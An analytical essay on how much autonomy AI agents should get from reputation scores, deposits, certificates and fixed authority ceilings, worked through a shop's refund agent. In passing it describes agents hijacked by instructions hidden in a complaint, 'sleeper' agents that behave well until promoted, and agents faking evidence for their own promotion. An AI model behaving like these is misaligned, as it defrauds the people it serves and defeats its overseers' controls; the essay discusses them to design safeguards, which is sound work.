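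A higher reset cost makes cheating less attractive, and more patience usually makes honesty worth more by comparison. A better reputation can work either way, because v appears on both sides. Supporters of scores are right that a reputable agent has more to lose, but it can also steal more. Without a stake, each extra dollar of business adds f/(1 − β) to the value of honesty and θ to the value of cheating. In Gatta and colleagues' baseline, the fee is 6 percent and the theft is 70 percent, so a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when β is below about 0.914.

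### An illustration in dollars

The amounts below are illustrative, scaled from that baseline. An agent buys stock for small shops and handles $10,000 of their money each month. It earns $600 a month in fees and could steal $7,000. Restarting under a new name costs $500, and a new name attracts only $100 of business a month. The operator values a dollar received next month at 90 cents.

Honesty is worth $600/0.1, or $6,000. Cheating is worth $7,000 − $500 + $54, or $6,554, so the agent cheats. The $54 is the value of a newcomer's fees from next month on. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

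| Monthly business | Change from the first case | Value of honesty | Value of cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | None | $6,000 | $6,554 | Cheat |
| $2,000 | Smaller reputation | $1,200 | $954 | Stay honest |
| $2,000 | Smaller reputation, free reset | $1,200 | $2,030 | Cheat |
| $10,000 | Next month's dollar worth 95 cents | $12,000 | $6,614 | Stay honest |
| $10,000 | $1,000 stake, costing 3 percent a month | $5,700 | $5,551 | Stay honest |

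The same agent that is honest with a spending limit of $2,000 a month starts to cheat when the limit reaches about $4,460. Shops that raise the limit because of the agent's excellent score could therefore cause the theft they thought the score ruled out. If resets are free, cheating is profitable at any limit, even a newcomer's $100.

A discount rate of 10 percent a month is steep for an established company, but more plausible for an operator who expects a rival's model to take most of its customers within the year.

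The smallest deposit that keeps the $10,000 agent honest is about $790. If the shops ignored its future business and relied on the deposit alone to make a single theft unprofitable, they would need about $6,080, which would cost the operator $180 of its $600 monthly fee. Reputation therefore reduces the required deposit by about $5,290, which is a good argument for combining scores with deposits rather than abandoning scores.

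The formula overstates the advantage of honesty. It assumes that standing barely changes, so an agent that starts again remains a newcomer more or less forever. Cheating would be more attractive if the agent could rebuild its reputation in a few months. The model also assumes that a cheat always loses the stake, which requires somebody to notice the theft and prove it.

### What the full model adds

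Gatta and colleagues then solved the full model numerically on a 300-by-300 grid of standings and measured the share of standings at which cheating was the best choice. Larger stakes and more patience generally shrank that share. When each update gave new information a weight of 0.1 percent, the results closely matched the formula. At weights of 10 and 20 percent, the results diverged from it, and a better reputation raised the temptation to cheat at some standings and lowered it at others.

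They also compared a cheat who has to start over under a new name with one who keeps the old name and takes a bad rating. Despite the trouble new names cause, cheating was generally attractive at fewer standings when the cheat had to start over, because a bad rating can be a very mild punishment. If each new rating has a weight of 1 percent, an agent with a level of 0.95 that steals everything it can falls only to about 0.94, and can soon steal again. Agents that alternate good and bad conduct under one name also exploit how slowly the score changes. A market that can detect a serious theft should close the account rather than just lower its score.

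Deposits can also make honest work worse. Funding a deposit makes extra business less profitable, so the operator has less reason to invest in the quality that attracts it. Gatta and colleagues prove that, among agents that always stay honest, the best level of effort never rises as the deposit grows, and can fall. They therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents cheating, preferably in an asset that the operator has little other use for or that earns interest while locked up.

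If the monthly cost of a deposited dollar exceeds 1 − β, a larger stake can increase the busiest agents' temptation to cheat. In the limiting case, this added temptation never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as that cost stays below the fee rate. Gatta and colleagues leave open what happens when the deposit costs more than the agent earns. Honest work would then lose money, so an honest operator would seem to have little reason to stay.

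### Why a deposit is not enough

Deposits influence people who want their money back, but they don't stop an outsider from hijacking somebody else's agent, for example by hiding instructions in a refund complaint. In *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, Hu and Rong (2025) give this kind of hijacking as one reason why reputation alone is a weak basis for trusting agents built on language models, because an agent with a spotless record can be manipulated in the middle of a task.

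Trust in an agent can rest on its own claims, credentials signed by others, cryptographic proof of what it did, stake (a deposit it loses if it misbehaves), reputation, or constraint, meaning technical limits on what it can do. Each has gaps. A proof can show that an agent ran a certain program correctly, but not that running it was a good idea. A stake fails to deter an agent that can steal more than the deposit, and the penalty comes too late to prevent a single catastrophic act. Constraints work whatever the agent intends, but make it less useful.

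Hu and Rong conclude that reputation should be "never a single gate". A score may affect which agents a customer sees first, how many requests they may make, and how often somebody checks their work, but it may not waive the basic safeguards. The safeguards depend on the action:

| Tier | Typical actions | Main safeguards | Role of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reading public data, writing drafts | Read-only access, rate limits | Helps choose an agent, doesn't control access |
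| T1 | Small, reversible payments | Signed instructions, narrow permissions, small deposit | Helps lift the limits on new agents |
| T2 | Actions with serious consequences | Proof or independent validation of each transaction, deposit matched to the worst loss | Ranks eligible agents, never replaces proof |
| T3 | Safety-critical actions | All of these, plus human oversight, fixed limits and the organization's own insurance | One signal among many |

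In the shop, a $40 refund might belong in T1 and a $10,000 refund in T2, where the agent would be checked however good its record. In practice, this position is closer to the previous one than it sounds. Tomašev and colleagues also want task-by-task permission for high-stakes work, and Hu and Rong loosen some T1 limits for agents that meet a minimum score. The two sides disagree about whether a good enough score can ever justify lighter checks on an expensive action. Hu and Rong base their argument for the tiers on known weaknesses of each mechanism and have not tested the tiers.

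The scheme also puts an agent on a new probation after a major change, such as new model weights or a new owner. This protects against someone who buys a trusted agent to exploit its record.

### Three public registries

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a standard that would let agents from different organizations find and assess each other. It uses Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger that no single company controls. The standard has three registries:

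- The identity registry gives each agent a lasting number and links it to a description of the agent's services.
- The reputation registry lets customers publish feedback. In a later draft, this is a score from 0 to 100, with optional details such as proof of payment.
- The validation registry lets an agent request an independent check of its work, and lets the validator publish the result. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, verify a cryptographic proof of the computation, or rely on tamper-resistant hardware.

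The standard calls for security "proportional to value at risk". Customer reviews might be enough for ordering a pizza, while a medical diagnosis would need stronger evidence. But the standard doesn't enforce this, since customers don't have to request validation, and deposits and penalties are left to whoever builds the validation services.

An agent's identity number can also stay the same while its owner changes. The later draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes identities transferable, so a cheat could buy a good record instead of earning one. The draft also acknowledges that Sybil identities, many accounts secretly run by one party, can still inflate an agent's reputation. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found signs of coordinated fake reviewing on all three blockchains it examined.

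### A spending limit that fake accounts cannot raise

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) accepts that people will create fake accounts and limits how much money those accounts can expose to theft. It replaces the global score with a network of links between agents, each with a dollar limit. If one agent has extended $10 of trust to another, payments relying on that link can total at most $10 at any one time.

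A payment goes through only if a chain of links, or several chains together, connects the payer to the payee with enough unused trust. The system then reserves that trust until the payer gives feedback. Positive feedback releases it and adds the payment's value to the payer's direct trust in the payee. Negative feedback destroys the reserved trust. If the payer gives no feedback by a deadline, the system releases the trust without adding any.

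Suppose honest agents have extended $20 of trust to a fraudster's accounts. Every chain from an honest payer to the fraudster must use some of that $20, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk at any moment. The fraudster can open another 10,000 accounts and declare unlimited trust among them, but only more trust from honest agents would raise the limit. A new provider can buy trust from a designated honest account, at a nonrefundable price of one dollar per dollar of trust. This is Friedman and Resnick's entry fee, with the price tied to how much the newcomer could steal.

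Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve on a network of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links derived from about six months of Ethereum transactions. They added up to 10,000 fake identities and compared AgentValve with two policies that let spending grow with an agent's total positive feedback. Those policies exposed 10,000 times as much money with 10,000 fakes as with one, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same. This result follows from the design because the fakes got no new trust from honest accounts. The test therefore mainly confirms that the software matches the proof.

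The results on ordinary payments are more informative. In the Ethereum network, 44 percent of sampled payments were impossible by any route because the accounts had too little trust between them. Even the loosest setting reported allowed only 50 percent of payments. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 accounts, the same setting allowed every payment. AgentValve therefore needs a mature market to be useful, and it isn't clear how a young market would mature while the system blocks half its payments. Processing a common payment costs between 4 and 21 cents, which is fine for a fifty-dollar purchase but too much for a one-cent data request.

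The limit also applies to losses at any one moment, not to total losses over time. A fraudster can do honest work, collect positive feedback until others trust him with more, and then steal. If customers notice the fraud only after the feedback deadline, the system has already released the trust, and he can steal again.

A fixed spending limit would deal with the first problem. In the earlier illustration, capping the agent's business at $4,000 a month makes honesty worth $2,400 and cheating $2,354, without a deposit. But the cap also rules out $6,000 of monthly business that an honest agent would have handled. It works only because a reset costs $500, so it doesn't remove the need for lasting identities.

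### The reply: make the operator accountable

Defenders of scores can answer that this argument holds only if agents are anonymous. Microsoft's network-repair agents can't open new accounts to escape a bad score. The shop probably buys its refund agent under contract from a vendor with a bank account and an address. Gatta and colleagues agree that verified identities, exclusion from the market and legal liability can deter agents from starting over under new identities, and their warning is about markets without these measures.

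In the illustration, raising the reset cost from $500 to about $1,060 is enough to make cheating unprofitable for the $10,000 agent. Legal liability also deters cheating as a deposit does, but without requiring honest operators to lock up money. Even a one-in-five chance of having to repay the $7,000 costs a cheat $1,400 on average, which is more than the $554 advantage of cheating.

However, a name on an account is not enough to make an operator accountable. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an agent's identity should link its operator, software version, authority over a wallet, permitted tasks and past behavior. Somebody also has to verify the operator and recognize a banned one who returns through a new shell company. One agent's bad record has to count against all of the operator's other agents.

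The victim then has to prove what happened. Hu and Rong describe one tool for this, the Agent Payments Protocol from Google, PayPal and others, in which signed "mandates" record what a user authorized an agent to buy. A mandate can show whether the user approved a purchase, but not whether the agent's reasoning was sound. The operator must also be within reach of a court and able to pay. Hu and Rong would accept ordinary pseudonyms in the lower tiers. In the higher tiers, they would tie agents to legal entities or to pseudonyms that still allow recourse, and they want organizational insurance for the most dangerous work.

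Most of these conditions can hold between the shop and an established vendor, and the vendor then has little reason to sacrifice its reputation for a quick gain. But the vendor's agent can still misread the returns policy or obey instructions hidden in a complaint. The shop may recover its money under the contract, but only a check or a limit on the agent would have stopped the payments.

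## The case against setting autonomy from a track record

Some researchers would start from checks and limits like these and give the agent's record little or no weight. In their view, an agent's authority should depend on how much damage it could do and on evidence about the system itself, such as which tools it has and how it behaves in tests. Because a $5,000 refund is hard to get back, a shop that took this view would require a person to approve it, no matter how many good recommendations the agent had made.

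### Autonomy as a design choice

The simplest argument is that designers choose how much autonomy an agent has, whatever it is capable of. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five levels of autonomy by the user's role in each.

| Level | User's role | How it might work in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Staff handle the request and ask the agent to look things up |
| 2 | Collaborator | Staff and agent divide the work, and staff can take over any part |
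| 3 | Consultant | The agent handles the request and asks staff for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks staff only to approve important actions or when it is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays every refund itself, and staff can only read the log or switch it off |

The same agent, asked to research the economic impact of generative AI, might suggest search terms at autonomy level 1 and deliver a finished report at level 5. Designers therefore can't choose the level from a good track record alone.

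That is true, but somebody still has to choose, and the agent's reliability is an obvious thing to consider. Even the paper's own method for measuring autonomy depends partly on ability. In an "assisted evaluation", testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks and class it as level 5 if it reaches the pass rate. Otherwise they add approvals, then advice, then more hands-on help until it passes, and they set its level by the help it needed. An agent that acts without asking but gets too much wrong could therefore get a low level, although nothing in its design would make it stop for approval.

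### Certificates instead of ratings

The same paper proposes autonomy certificates. A developer would give a working copy of the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, along with evidence that the agent operates at a certain autonomy level and no higher. The outside body would run private tests and certify a maximum level for the agent when it uses a specific set of tools in a specific environment. A level 4 certificate would assure the shop that the agent stops for approval when it should, but not that its refund decisions are right.

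*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate that covers the decisions too. It states whether one version of an agent is approved, conditionally approved or rejected for specified actions, rules and level of autonomy. An agent that will act alone must be tested on more scenarios and reach a higher pass mark than one that only makes suggestions. Software generates the scenarios from a formal description of the industry's regulations, so they can cover rules that seldom matter in everyday work.

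Testing has an advantage over ratings because testers can choose the cases, while a shop's record contains only the requests that customers happened to make. Tuan and Sanyal ran an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank, in a trial where its decisions had no effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list. A simulation then showed that the cause was a faulty setting that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The bank would have learned little about that fault from an overall success rate.

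However, a test result is also a record of past behavior, on cases that somebody made up. Tuan and Sanyal tried their method of generating test scenarios in financial technology, banking, insurance and healthcare. The scenarios covered 48.3 percent of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for a common method that invents typical customers. An agent could therefore pass every test without being tested on about half of the requirements.

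Certificates go out of date as well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* would require developers to renew them whenever the agent's tools, model or environment change, perhaps with a faster procedure for minor updates. A vendor that updates its agent every month would need a new certificate each time. If the agent changes without anyone noticing, the certificate stays the same, whereas a score would fall once staff began correcting more refunds. A shop with a certified agent therefore still needs a record of its refunds to see what the tests missed.

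### Who may approve a promotion

Even excellent evidence about an agent doesn't by itself determine how much authority the agent should have. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) separates the evidence about an agent, the claims it supports, the policy for acting on those claims, and the authority the agent receives. A score-based system often combines all four in one threshold.

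Evidence about an agent must be valid, meaning genuine and unexpired, and it must apply to the agent's current situation. A test of the refund agent in an ordinary week may still be valid in the Christmas rush, but it is weak evidence of how the agent will cope with ten times as many requests.

An agent's principal (the person or organization it works for) sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Below that ceiling, software can expand or reduce that authority as the evidence and the policy allow. The policy may also require human approval for some actions. Only the principal or another authorized governance process can raise the ceiling. An agent can't increase its own authority by learning a new skill or reporting its own success.

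Shajari tested the idea on a trading agent connected to a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered a state that the earlier evaluation had not covered, the software withdrew live trading and let the agent only propose practice orders of up to $1,000, which a human had to approve. It restored the agent's authority when the market returned to normal. The agent had not changed or made a mistake, so a score based on its results would have given no warning before the losses began.

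Another test applied two policies to the same evidence. The cautious one again stopped live trading and cut the limit to $1,000, while the more tolerant one let the agent continue trading live with a limit of $5,000. The difference came entirely from how much risk each policy accepted.

These tests confirm that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules would prevent losses. Shajari also did not test gradual promotion. The main weakness is that somebody must list in advance the conditions on which the evidence depends. If nobody had listed the state of the market, the software would have left the agent's limit at $10,000. A score reacts late, but it needs no such list, because it falls when failures increase, whatever the cause.

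### A ceiling that no record can raise

Shajari's scheme can count an agent's operating record as evidence, so it restricts scores more than it replaces them. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) states the restriction more exactly, allowing performance to affect an agent's authority "only if it also fixes a bound that no performance can move".

When a user grants authority, the user fixes a set of permitted effects, B. At any later time t, the system may propose a different set based on the agent's performance, and the agent gets only the part that lies within B:

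active authority at time t = proposed authority at time t ∩ B

Only a new grant from the user can replace B, because an agent often produces the evidence for its own promotion. A coding agent, for example, may write the code, run the tests and report that they passed. Such evidence can help decide how much of B to activate, but a compromised agent could fake it, so in the worst case the agent can still use everything in B. A tighter guarantee requires something the agent can't produce by itself, such as an independent evaluation or a new human signature.

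Zhang and Zhang prove that an agent can't exceed its ceiling if a monitor outside the agent's control checks every action and correctly identifies its effects. Their second safeguard suspends the grant if the agent or its situation changes in a way the user did not allow for, even if the next action is harmless.

The shop could set a ceiling of $200 per refund and start the agent with a limit of $50, which a good record might raise as far as the ceiling. This seems a sensible compromise, since the shop gets most of the time savings of a score and knows the most it can lose on any one refund. But it would also need a daily limit on total refunds. A hijacked agent that paid $200 to each of 500 wrong customers would cost the shop $100,000 without exceeding the ceiling, because the proof covers only the limits on payments, not whether the payments are justified.

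### Why success on small tasks may not carry over

A ceiling matters more because an agent's record on small tasks may not predict how it will handle large ones. Promotion gives the agent work that its record doesn't cover. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from testing code to releasing it. The model, instructions and tools may stay the same, but the agent's mistakes can now affect the people who use the software.

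The mix of tasks often changes too. Suppose the shop's agent always mishandles orders from business customers, which account for 1 percent of refunds under $50 and 40 percent of those over $1,000. After 1,000 small refunds, the agent has 990 successes and 10 failures, which gives it a beta score of 0.989. This passes the 0.98 threshold that Li and colleagues use as an example. The score is accurate for small refunds, but the agent will get 40 percent of large refunds wrong if the shop promotes it to handle them.

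Higher stakes would be a problem even if the error rate stayed at 1 percent. If each error costs the full refund, the average loss per request is 50 cents on $50 refunds and $50 on $5,000 refunds. The shop would hardly notice the smaller loss, but the larger one could be more than it saves on staff time.

Promotion also increases the temptation to cheat. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* considers a "sleeper" agent that cooperates until it gets dangerous permissions and then misuses them. While its permissions are limited, a sleeper can have the same clean record as an honest agent, so more clean results at that level don't help tell them apart.

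Supporters of scores can reasonably reply that the shop could have the agent recommend decisions on large refunds while staff still make them, as in Weber and Taneja's sandbox. In the example above, a trial on 50 large refunds would produce about 20 mistakes, so the shop would not promote the agent. This addresses the change in tasks, although a trial of that size may miss mistakes that are both rare and severe. It would also not catch sleepers, which would recommend the right decisions for as long as staff were checking.

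Failure on small tasks is also stronger evidence about how an agent will handle large ones than success is. An agent that often misreads the returns policy on $50 refunds will probably misread it on $5,000 ones, but success on the small refunds doesn't resolve any of the problems above. This supports the designs that let a score reduce an agent's autonomy automatically but have a person decide on any increase.

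### Does trust itself create exposure?

Another objection is that trust can make a system less safe even when the trusted agent means no harm. In *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) call this the Trust-Vulnerability Paradox. They argue that trust helps agents work together but also makes them reveal and permit more than they should.

In their experiments, one agent held sensitive information, such as salaries or a warehouse code, and another asked for help with a task. Xu and colleagues set the first agent's trust in the second to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. They ran 1,488 conversations across 19 scenarios, using four language models and three software frameworks for coordinating agents. Their main measure was the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the first agent revealed more than the task required. With the framework they used most,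 the rates were:

| Model | Trust 0.1 | Trust 0.5 | Trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

The rate also depended on the framework. With DeepSeek on another framework, AutoGen, it was already 38 percent at low trust and rose to 56 percent at high trust.

Two defenses helped. One split each secret among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. This reduced Llama's rate from 71 to 38 percent at high trust. At low trust, the rate rose from 5 to 15 percent, partly because the extra messages counted as slight exposure. The other added a guardian agent that checked messages before they were sent, which reduced Llama's high-trust rate to 36 percent.

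These effects are large, but they are weak evidence against reputation scores because none of the agents had earned any trust. The researchers wrote the trust into the instructions, with phrases such as "you trust Jay very much". The experiment shows how models respond when told to trust a partner, not what happens when a partner has a long record of good work.

Some of the disclosures were also arguably reasonable. In one scenario, a gold warehouse is on fire and an employee needs the entry code to help move the gold. In the framework the researchers used most, GPT and DeepSeek never revealed the code at the lowest trust level and always revealed it at the two higher ones. This counted as over-exposure because the instructions said to keep the code secret, but many managers would also reveal it. There is also no good evidence for the other half of the paradox, that trust improves the work.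 The task success rates that Xu and colleagues give for Llama are the same as its over-exposure rates.

The results do support one precaution, which is to keep scores out of a language model's instructions and let ordinary software use them to grant or refuse access. A model that is told its partner has a score of 0.9 may be more likely to reveal secrets.

*Trust-Gated Capability Control* proposes a design of this kind to solve the paradox. The software withdraws each permission when trust falls below that permission's threshold. It also rates the reliability of an agent's claims separately from its cooperativeness, so a sleeper can't make up for false claims by being cooperative. In a numerical simulation, the software withdrew a sleeper's permissions within a few interactions after its claims became unreliable. But the design depends on a check that can detect unreliable claims, and detecting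 them is often the hardest part in practice.

### Permission set by the risk of the action

The alternative is to start with the action's risk. *SoK* sets this risk by the action's worst rating for confidentiality, irreversibility or scope, then divides the current level of trust by it. If the result is high, the agent acts alone; if it is in the middle, a person must confirm the action; and if it is low, the system refuses.

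On this view, trust depends mostly on the task at hand. It falls if the agent gets its information from an unreliable source, its model gives inconsistent answers, or it uses an unverified tool. An agent with a perfect record can therefore get a low rating when it acts on a stranger's email.

Suppose the shop's agent has a trust level of 0.6, and the shop requires a ratio of 2 for acting alone and 1 for asking a person. These numbers are illustrative:

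| Refund | Risk | Trust divided by risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 0.2 | 3.0 | The agent pays |
| $400 | 0.4 | 1.5 | A person decides |
| $10,000 | 0.9 | 0.67 | The system refuses |

*SoK* applies the rule to an incident from December 2025, in which an agent on the Doubao AI Phone reportedly caused WeChat and Alipay to freeze users' accounts. The users had asked it to buy tickets or sale items, and it tapped the screen so fast that the apps wrongly flagged it as a malicious bot. The agent had permission to tap the screen, and the requests were legitimate. The survey gives the user's instruction full trust (1.0), the purpose 0.9 and the inhuman tapping speed 0.2. The product of these scores, 0.18, divided by a risk of 0.9 gives 0.2. This is far below the required 1.2, so the system would have stopped the agent. But the survey chose these numbers after the incident, so the case illustrates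 the rule and does not test it.

The example also sets an upper limit on risk, although the survey doesn't describe it that way. Trust can't exceed 1, so a required trust-to-risk ratio of 1.2 rules out any action with a risk above 0.83, however trustworthy the agent is. Below that limit, trust still affects whether an action is allowed, and a designer could easily include the agent's record in the trust score.

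Most supporters and critics of scores would probably give the shop the same advice about the $40 and $10,000 refunds. They would disagree about the $400 refund, where a good record could let the staff skip a review but a wrong payment would still be a noticeable loss.

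## What heavier penalties for failure do to a score

A good record can settle the argument over the $400 refund only if it lets the shop work out how often the agent gets such refunds wrong. The beta score estimates that rate when successes and failures count equally. Many designs for AI agents instead use a failure weight, w, so that one failure counts as much as three or ten successes. The result still looks like a success rate, so people may mistake it for one.

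### Trust is lost faster than it is gained

The idea behind weighting failures more heavily is older than AI agents. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, partly explained public distrust of the people who manage risks such as nuclear power by an "asymmetry principle", which holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In his research, bad events changed people's reported trust far more than good ones did. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern when they asked 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. However, *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) found in two surveys that people's initial trust in an industry mattered, as well as whether the news was good or bad.

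Those surveys were about industries. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, studied trust in machines, using data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. The drones were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable at flagging possible threats, and the participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang modeled each person's trust as a beta score with its own starting counts, success weight and failure weight, and chose the values that best fitted that person's ratings.

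The failure weight was generally larger. Guo and Yang show how the weights were distributed across participants but don't give a typical ratio. The weights of 50 and 20 in one of their diagrams are an illustration, so 2.5 is not an estimate of the human failure weight. Their model's predictions had a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models.

The model doesn't fit some participants, whose trust swung up and down unpredictably, or four others, who reported almost no trust throughout. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three types among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses on a drone's advice. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), 91 of 130 people followed the beta pattern, 25 stayed distrustful and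 14 had trust that swung up and down.

Even at w = 1, a failure moves a good agent's beta score further than a success does, so part of the asymmetry needs no extra weight. Guo and Yang's fitted weights account for the remaining asymmetry.

All of this describes how people react to failure. It doesn't show that reacting this way gives a better estimate of what a machine will do next. To find that out, we need to do the arithmetic.

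### The long-run score

Suppose an agent succeeds with a fixed probability p. After n tasks it will have about np successes and n(1 − p) failures, and each failure counts w times. Put these into the beta formula:

score = (np + 1) / (np + wn(1 − p) + 2)

Now divide the top and bottom by n. As n grows, the 1/n and 2/n from the prior shrink to nothing, and the score settles at

T = p / (p + w(1 − p))

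A forgetting factor γ doesn't change the formula. The discounted successes level off around p/(1 − γ) and the weighted failures around w(1 − p)/(1 − γ), so the common divisor cancels. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* proves the formula this way, and the average score in its simulation came within 0.007 of the prediction. Guo and Yang had published an equivalent formula six years earlier, and *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) also gives one in terms of the failure rate.

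With p = 0.9 and w = 3, the score is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. An agent that gets one request in ten wrong therefore looks like one that gets one in four wrong.

| True success rate | Long-run score, w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Weighting failures by w divides the odds of success by w, so with w = 3, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1. This never changes which of two agents ranks higher, because a higher success rate p always gives a higher score T. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* calls the score conservative because it never exceeds the true success rate. That description is reasonable, but a score that is too low will overstate next month's losses if somebody uses it to predict them.

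Anyone who knows w can undo the distortion:

p = wT / (1 + (w − 1)T)

For T = 0.75 and w = 3, this gives 2.25/2.5, or 0.9. A system that publishes weighted scores should therefore publish the weight too.

The same formula shows that, in the long run, a fixed weight does nothing that a higher threshold wouldn't do. Requiring a score of 0.98 with w = 3 is the same as requiring a true success rate of 99.3 percent. A designer who tightens both the weight and the threshold is turning one knob twice, and may end up with a much stricter rule than intended. (An escalating penalty, which grows with each failure, behaves differently: it drives the long-run score of any agent with a constant failure rate above zero down to zero.)

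In the short run, a heavier weight makes each failure lower the score more, which can change the ranking. At w = 3, the shop's agent, with 18 successes and 2 failures, scores 19/26, or 0.73. A newcomer with two successes and no failures scores 0.75. The shop would rank an agent it knows almost nothing about above one that has been right 18 times out of 20. At w = 1, the newcomer still scores 0.75, but the shop's agent scores 0.86.

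Weighting failures more heavily makes the score more accurate in one case, when customers report failures less often than successes. If they report every success but only one failure in three, the unweighted score will be too high, and a weight of 3 corrects it exactly in the long run, because each reported failure stands for three real ones. But this correction requires an estimate of how many failures go unreported, and it doesn't justify a larger weight on the grounds that failures are harmful.

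### When the weight depends on the harm

The more common reason for treating failures differently is that some do more harm than others. With severity weights, a leaked customer file lowers an agent's score more than a slow reply does. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a defense against sleeper agents, multiplies unsafe acts by a penalty factor "much greater than 1" and then by a second factor for how critical the task is.

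*KYA* deducts points from a score that starts at 50 out of 100. It deducts 2 points when the system refuses a tool call because the user lacks the right role, 3 when the agent tries to use a tool outside its list, 10 for a data leak, and 15 for an attempt to reach another customer's data. An agent could therefore lose as many points as it would for a data leak just by passing on requests from five users who lacked the right role.

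For a beta score, the formula extends easily. If failures of type 1 happen at rate q₁ with weight w₁, failures of type 2 at rate q₂ with weight w₂, and so on, the score settles at

T = p / (p + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …)

The formula combines the failure rates into one weighted sum, so very different agents can get the same score. Suppose Agent A fails 10 percent of the time, always at weight 1. Its score is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.90. Agent B fails 1 percent of the time, always at weight 11. Its score is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.11), which is also 0.90. Even if the shop knows the weights, it can't work out the two failure rates from one score.

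The two agents deserve the same score if the severity weights match the costs of their mistakes, because they then do about the same harm. If each of A's mistakes costs $50 and each of B's costs $550, then over 1,000 requests A loses $5,000 from 100 mistakes and B loses $5,500 from 10. Both lose about $5.56 per successful request, so the score is a decent measure of average cost in this case.

But the score would be a poor guide to supervision. Staff who spot-check A's work will find a mistake in one of every ten requests, on average, and soon learn what A gets wrong. They would have to check about a hundred of B's requests to find one mistake. If B's mistakes all involve large refunds to business customers, the shop could review only those refunds and let B do everything else alone, but it can't learn from the score that the mistakes follow this pattern.

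The equality also depends on getting the weight right. If B's mistakes actually cost $5,000 each, B loses $50,000 over the same 1,000 requests, ten times as much as A. But with a weight of 11, both agents still score 0.90.

### Ten observations from one failure

Weights also distort the beta score's measure of how much evidence supports it. The formula counts every unit of weight as an observation, so it records one failure at weight 10 as ten separate failures, even though the agent has done only one task.

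At w = 1, a new agent that fails its first task has a score of 0.33, and its true success rate has a 95 percent probability of lying between 0.01 and 0.84, so the shop knows very little about it. At w = 10, the same failure gives a score of 0.08 and a range of 0.002 to 0.29, and the shop would conclude with great confidence that the agent fails at least 71 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues' certainty measure rises from 0.25 to about 0.72, so a rule that waits for enough certainty before acting would act much too early.

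Weighting successes and failures equally gives the shop's agent, which has 18 successes and 2 failures, a range of 0.70 to 0.97. If failures get a weight of 10, the range is about 0.32 to 0.63, which doesn't overlap with the first. A long record makes the error worse, because the weighted range narrows around the wrong number.

Weighting successes causes the same problem in reverse. *DynaTrust* applies its task-criticality factor to safe acts as well as unsafe ones, so one success on a critical task also counts as several.

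### Separate scores for separate harms

One way out is to count each kind of outcome separately and apply weights only when somebody needs a summary. Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Robust and Scalable Trust Management for Collaborative Intrusion Detection*, did this for programs that watch computers for break-ins and ask one another how dangerous an alert is. Each program grades the answers it receives on a scale of satisfaction, with ten levels in the simulations, and keeps one count per level. Its trust in another program is a weighted average of the estimated share at each level. The weights never touch the counts, so the amount of evidence stays honest, and changing the weights doesn't require anyone to rebuild the record. (Fung and colleagues do penalize underestimating a danger more than overestimating it, but they do so when grading each answer, before it enters the counts.)

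The shop could use three classes: right, wrong at small cost, and wrong at large cost. With the Dirichlet version of the beta score, after 1,000 requests the two agents would look like this:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, small error, large error | 900, 100, 0 | 990, 0, 10 |
| Estimated rate of small errors | 10.0% | 0.07% |
| Estimated rate of large errors | 0.07% | 1.1% |
| One score, weights 1 and 11 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

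The 0.07 percent comes entirely from the prior, since neither agent has made that kind of error yet. The shop could now set a separate limit for each class and demote B without affecting A.

*GroundEval* (2026), a method for testing agents on tasks with known answers, reduces an agent's combined score when the agent breaks rules about what information it may use. The reduction grows faster than the violations. At a 50 percent violation rate, an agent keeps only a quarter of its score, so 0.96 becomes 0.24, the same score as an agent that follows the rules but is usually wrong. *GroundEval* therefore also reports the unadjusted score and the violation rates, which is easy to do and solves most of this problem.

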